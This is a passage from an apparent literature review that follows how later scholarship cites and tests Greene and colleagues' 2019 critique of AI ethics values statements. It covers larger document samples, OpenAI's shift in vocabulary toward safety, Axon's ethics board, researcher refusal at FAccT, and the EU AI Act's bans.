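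Bietti illustrates this with surveillance. Some people object that it discourages self-development, and they might accept data collection that helps people pursue worthwhile goals. Others object to the harm it causes, and would want rules that reduce discrimination. A third group objects that covert and unequal surveillance fails to treat people as equals, which might justify a complete ban. All three groups can agree that surveillance is unjust and still want different laws, so they have to argue about which reason is strongest.

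Bietti argues that moral inquiry loses its value when an employer limits where it can lead, so her defence of moral reasoning is not a defence of corporate ethics. An in-house philosopher isn't free to follow the argument if they may suggest corrections to a face recognition system but may not ask whether the police should have it. In the same special issue, the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that industry can capture law too. Passing a law therefore may not solve the problem that Wagner described.

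Bietti takes seriously the criticism by Greene and colleagues that corporate ethics concentrates on technical adjustments and neglects structural injustice. She blames Nemitz, not Greene and colleagues, for the sharp division between ethics and law. But she cites their paper among critical work that prefers participatory democracy and activism, and then says that companies and critics alike obscure the role of moral inquiry.

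As a charge against the 2019 paper, that is mostly unfair, because Greene and colleagues were asking for a broader ethical conversation.

The objection is partly right, though, because Greene and colleagues don't argue for the aims they say the statements dropped, and frame analysis can't justify those aims. Suppose most residents of a neighbourhood vote for face recognition cameras, while a minority expect to be the ones the police stop. Giving the community control doesn't settle what the majority owes the minority. Deciding that takes the kind of reasoning Bietti defends.

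Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, replies that if companies can misuse ethics so easily, this may reveal a weakness in the dominant kind, which consists of general principles. He prefers to start from particular problems and draws on casuistry, the practice of reasoning by comparing cases. His evidence comes from Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who served in the 1970s on the American commission that wrote the Belmont Report. Its members had very different beliefs but usually agreed about what to do in a specific case, and they began to disagree when they turned to principles. This is encouraging, but a company that chose the cases could still exclude awkward ones.

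### From public statements to internal review

Van Maanen accurately quotes Greene and colleagues on the idea that values statements make some practices seem legitimate and others not. Other writers present the paper as being more about the internal affairs of companies than it is. Metcalf and colleagues cite it for the observation that "corporate boards have released statements of principles", although Axon's board was the only one of the seven organisations in the paper's sample that belonged to a single commercial firm. Bietti presents the paper's criticisms as applying to practices such as embedding ethicists in industry.

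Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, strays furthest from what Greene and colleagues wrote. He cites them for research showing that ethical review mechanisms suffer from "ambiguity, limited authority, unclear escalation pathways, and competing commercial incentives", but they did no such research. The closest their paper comes is a remark that review by Axon's ethics board did not commit the company to any particular decision. *Owning Ethics* would have been a better source, since its interviewees discussed where ethics staff should sit in the hierarchy and whom they should report to.

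Frimpong studies how ethical oversight within companies loses influence under competitive pressure. He calls this ethics suppression and distinguishes it from ethics washing, because the company's commitments may be sincere. Working alone, he used public documents to compare Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and concluded that oversight at all four had less authority than its visibility suggested. The evidence is uneven. He concedes that conflict is less visible at Microsoft, but still counts it as part of the pattern.

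His remedies include giving reviewers the power to delay or veto a deployment. A veto would allow refusal, an option almost absent from the seven statements. But the company would still choose the reviewers, and the people it planned to use the system on would still depend on those reviewers to object.

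## Whether the paper's claims hold in larger samples and later years

Most of the critics discussed so far accept Greene and colleagues' description of values statements. But that description is based on seven hand-picked documents, the newest from May 2018. Other researchers have since read far more documents, and some of the seven organisations have acted in ways that test the description.

### Seven statements against 112

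*AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) is the best check on Greene and colleagues' sample of seven organisations. It compares 112 documents from 25 countries, published between January 2016 and July 2019. Schiff and colleagues use Greene and colleagues' idea of an ethical frame, meaning a set of assumptions about what the problems are and who should solve them. Greene and colleagues described assumptions that all seven organisations shared, while Schiff and colleagues looked for differences between governments, private organisations (mostly companies) and non-governmental organisations (NGOs).

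Two researchers coded each document separately and then settled their disagreements. They scored 25 ethical topics as absent, minor or substantive, and recorded how many people took part in drafting it and whether the drafters discussed specific laws.

| | Public sector | NGOs | Private sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 54 | 32 | 26 |
| Average topics covered, out of 25 | 16.6 | 15.5 | 12 |
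| Drafting | About three-quarters at least partly open | Similar to public sector | About three-quarters closed |
| Detailed discussion of law | More than half | One in three | One in five |
| Average length in pages | 39 | 46 | 14 |

The private sector results fit the 2019 paper well. Companies gave relatively high priority to topics such as bias and transparency, for which they could offer technical fixes. Schiff and colleagues use Greene and colleagues' point about design to warn that this emphasis can keep business practices out of the discussion. Some of the gap between sectors may exist only because company documents were much shorter. On the topics they covered, companies went into about as much depth as the other sectors.

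The claim about expert oversight holds up less well. Schiff and colleagues conclude that the sectors disagree about who should decide, because governments and NGOs mostly drafted their documents in a participatory way and companies mostly didn't. However, they gave their top score for participation to any process that involved several organisations or many people, so a series of workshops for engineers could score as highly as a public consultation. Greene and colleagues also complained that the people consulted had little power to change anything, which the score doesn't measure, though Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that participation can be for show. So governments and NGOs consulted more people than companies did, but they may not have given non-experts more of a say.

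Six of the seven statements in the 2019 paper came from nonprofits or academic groups, and Schiff and colleagues would probably have classed most of them as NGO documents. But in their results, it is the company documents that look narrow and closed. The 2019 paper may therefore describe corporate statements better than the kind it mostly studied.

Greene and colleagues left out government documents, which make up almost half of the larger collection. Schiff and colleagues found that these documents stressed economic growth and unemployment more than the others did, and often treated ethics as a side issue or even an obstacle to innovation. Governments that expected AI to destroy jobs tended to recommend retraining and paid less attention to reforming the social safety net. This extends the 2019 complaint by suggesting that an economic outlook limits debate even where no company is in charge.

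Half of the paper's argument remains untested in the larger sample because Schiff and colleagues did not record whether drafters treated AI as inevitable or offered the option of not building it.

### The Montreal exception

Hagendorff reports that the Montreal Declaration was the only one of the 21 guidelines he reviewed to address democratic control, which gives some support to Greene and colleagues' view that drafters shielded AI from democratic intervention. His claims about the whole sample need some caution, though, because he also says that none of the 21 discussed existential threats, but the Asilomar AI Principles, which are in his sample, call for planning against existential risks. His sample also leaves out the Toronto Declaration, whose drafters wanted affected groups to have decision-making power.

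Greene and colleagues saw no such exception in Montreal because they read the draft, which contained open questions such as whether AI development should be neutral or should try to reduce inequality. Hagendorff credits the drafters with forbidding the use of AI to impose a way of life on people, a rule that appears in the final version. In that version, published by Université de Montréal, the drafters also say that citizens should be able to deliberate on the objectives of public AI systems that significantly affect their lives, and on the limits of those systems' use. This provision covers only public systems, so it gives citizens no similar say over what a company builds.

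*The Montreal Declaration*, a Robohub article by one of the organisers, describes the goal as laying the basis for new rules and laws. That aim is more political than those Greene and colleagues found in the statements they read.

The consultation was closer to what they criticised. The organisers gave small groups scenarios set in 2025, with the systems already in use. In one, an AI in a primary school detects learning disabilities and recommends how to teach each child. In another, a robot monitors an elderly woman's dementia and prepares her pills. Participants raised serious objections, such as that a profile might follow a child through school. The organisers then asked them for recommendations that would allow "a responsible rollout and use of AI in Quebec", as Université de Montréal explains. This process would presumably score as highly participatory on Schiff and colleagues' measure,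 even though the task was based on the assumption that the systems would arrive. The final text contains several prohibitions, so the scenarios didn't rule out every refusal. But they show that organisers can invite more people into a discussion without offering them more options.

### OpenAI's vocabulary

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) followed one of the seven organisations, OpenAI, over a much longer period. Of 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025, only 16 (3.8%) contained any form of the word "ethic". Eleven of those 16 used an "ethic" word just once, and the article that used one most often announced a new compliance chief whose previous job title at Uber included the word "ethics". In 2024 alone, the articles used "safe", "safety" and related words 687 times, and "risk" 386 times.

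The word was more common in research publications that OpenAI staff wrote or co-wrote, appearing in 31 of 180 (17.2%). Two of the three publications that used it most had outside co-authors.

Wilfley and colleagues cite Greene and colleagues twice for the idea that organisations favour some vocabularies and sideline the language of justice. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into talk of safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and that this is ethics washing.

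The paper's counts show a striking contrast, but they don't show that OpenAI gave up an earlier ethical vocabulary. No article used an "ethic" word from 2015 to 2018, and the most uses came in 2024. The counts also aren't adjusted for how much OpenAI published, so some of the growth in "safety" may just reflect more publishing. The yearly figures for "ethics" add up to 16, the number of articles, even though five articles used the word more than once, so they may count articles while the other figures count words. Correcting this would add at most ten uses over the whole decade, which hardly matters next to 687 in one year.

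A bigger difficulty is that the same word can mean different things. Most of the 143 uses of "policy" in 2017 were technical rather than about government. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, a policy is the rule the system uses to choose its actions. Wilfley and colleagues noticed this by looking at the neighbouring words. "Safety" is similarly broad. It covers both a software environment for experiments and OpenAI's commitments on child safety, which are an ethical matter whether or not an article uses the word "ethics".

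Greene and colleagues' argument never depended on the word "ethics". They treated the OpenAI Charter as a statement of ethics when the company's articles didn't use the word at all. Finding out whether the assumptions they described persist would require reading the passages about safety to see who OpenAI thinks should judge it and whether OpenAI ever considers stopping. Wilfley and colleagues found that "safety" increasingly appeared alongside words for testing, compliance and evaluation, so OpenAI probably still sees these as matters for experts. Testing the charge of ethics washing would require evidence about what the company did.

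### The authors' follow-up

Greene and his co-authors returned to the subject in a later chapter on AI governance (Stark and colleagues), where they say that "little has changed". They give two main examples. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted principles in 2019 that, on their reading, promote AI development instead of regulating or curtailing it. The Vatican's 2020 call for AI ethics, which IBM and Microsoft co-signed, repeated familiar values such as transparency and inclusion. The examples are reasonable, but the chapter contains no new coding of statements, so it adds little to the evidence that the framing persisted.

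The main contribution of the chapter by Stark and colleagues is to extend the 2019 paper's criticism of values statements to technical tools for fairness, national strategies, industry standards, human rights frameworks and the treatment of AI as a matter of national security. They argue that each kind of mechanism has in practice supported the corporate and state power behind AI. This matters for the view that principles need enforcement, because a standard can be much more precise than a principle and still leave the same people in charge. For instance, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) set up an ethics certification programme, and organisations had to buy corporate membership to take part.

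Stark and colleagues are less hostile to particular mechanisms than this general argument suggests. They call local restrictions on face recognition a "welcome regulatory first step", and they see promise in requiring institutions to assess the risks of an automated system before using it. They also think human rights frameworks could be useful if applied "both carefully and radically", though they worry that these protect political liberties better than economic equality.

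### What happened to Axon's board

Axon's ethics board is the best test of what a panel of experts can do without a veto. In June 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on police body cameras, partly because the technology was not reliable enough and performed unequally across racial groups. Axon accepted the advice and said it would not sell such a product for the time being. Readers of the 2019 paper might not have expected the board to persuade a company to hold back a product.

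But the board's objection was largely about accuracy. Better software can resolve that objection, but not the civil rights groups' objection to the product itself.

In 2022, Axon disregarded the board's advice. A majority of members had voted against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers, but after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras with face recognition. Axon had followed its advisers' recommendation on face recognition for several years, but it had always been free to stop. This is close to Greene and colleagues' point that review by stakeholders commits a company to nothing in particular.

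### Refusal among researchers

Another of the seven organisations, FATML, grew into a forum where researchers openly discuss not building things. Stark and colleagues recount that it ran yearly workshops from 2014 to 2018, organised mostly by computer scientists. A conference, FAT*, followed in 2018 and later became FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. At the 2020 meeting, Stark and four others organised a session titled "When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy".

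Weinberg (2022), in *Rethinking Fairness*, reviewed 58 critical works on fairness in machine learning and drew heavily on this conference. She uses Greene and colleagues' argument in two ways, to warn that companies may co-opt criticism and to point out that ethical debate often skips the question of whether to build a system at all. (She slightly misquotes them on corporate power, without changing the sense.)

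One of the works she describes is an example of refusal in practice. Chelsea Barabas and colleagues worked with community organisers on bail reform in the United States, where courts use software to predict which defendants are risky to release. The researchers lacked the data they needed on what happened to defendants, and they refused on ethical grounds to improve the prediction tools. Instead, they built a model that estimated how likely a judge was to violate the Constitution by setting unaffordable bail without due process. They did not intend anyone to use it, but wanted to make people think about why only defendants receive risk scores.

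Weinberg does not link that project to the 2019 paper, so it is better to treat it as a parallel development. The same applies to work by Andrew Selbst and colleagues, who warned in 2019 of a "solutionism trap", the failure to see that the best solution may not involve technology. Researchers in the community that had produced one of the public statements had thus already raised the option that Greene and colleagues found missing from those statements.

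A researcher who refuses to improve a tool doesn't stop anyone else from improving it. Refusal also leaves the decision with experts, even if they listened to organisers first. Momin Malik, another author in Weinberg's survey, goes further. He distinguishes consultation from real participation, in which the people affected help to define the problem, design the system and test it, and can veto it. This would answer both parts of the 2019 complaint, because it allows a system not to be built and gives that choice to people outside the profession. The practical obstacles are large. In one study Weinberg cites, which involved interviews and workshops with 48 machine learning practitioners, participants said they would struggle to fit feedback from less powerful groups into their existing work.

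Weinberg reports the view of Solon Barocas, a founder of FATML, that companies have co-opted the field's work to justify collecting more data. Her own survey had funding from a programme that the US National Science Foundation ran with Amazon. She criticises the programme for assuming from the start that AI is good for society, so such funding evidently doesn't prevent criticism. But the programme's stated aim was to encourage people to accept AI, and a project that concluded against building something would work against that aim.

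### Who gets to say no

Companies, workers and governments have all found ways to put limits on AI, and they differ most in who makes the decision.

OpenAI's promise in its Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival is an early example. Greene and colleagues quote a phrase from this clause but present it as a plan to collaborate and omit the commitment to stop competing, which makes the Charter look a little less restrained than it was. Still, OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safe enough and close enough to success, and the rival would keep building.

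Workers have sometimes made a company change its decision. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a US Defense Department contract, after its employees protested in 2018, and Hagendorff suggests that fear for the company's reputation may have played a part. Stark and colleagues treat this kind of action, which they call Tech Won't Build It, as a model for governing AI. They argue that the workers claimed a say because their labour makes the products, not because of their qualifications. The distinction is fair, but Google's engineers are still insiders, and the people a system watches may have no allies among them.

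The European Union's AI Act is the strongest evidence that refusal has become a real option. Since February 2025 it has been illegal in the EU to use AI for certain kinds of social scoring, to build face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet, or to infer people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. Elected politicians and national governments, rather than developers, decided on these bans. The Act is weaker on the police, who may still use real-time face recognition in public places for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, if national law allows it and they obtain authorisation.

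American campaigners have targeted that kind of policing. Stark and colleagues say that social justice groups such as the Movement for Black Lives often prompted the local restrictions on face recognition. They say that the drafters of values statements usually start with abstract principles, while the movement starts with the community it wants, one without police or prisons, and works back to policies. One such policy is democratic oversight of the technology that public bodies buy and use. This is a concrete example of the alternatives that the 2019 paper mentions briefly, and it lets the people who would live with the system decide. The local laws that followed are much narrower than the movement's platform, and most leave private companies free to use face recognition.
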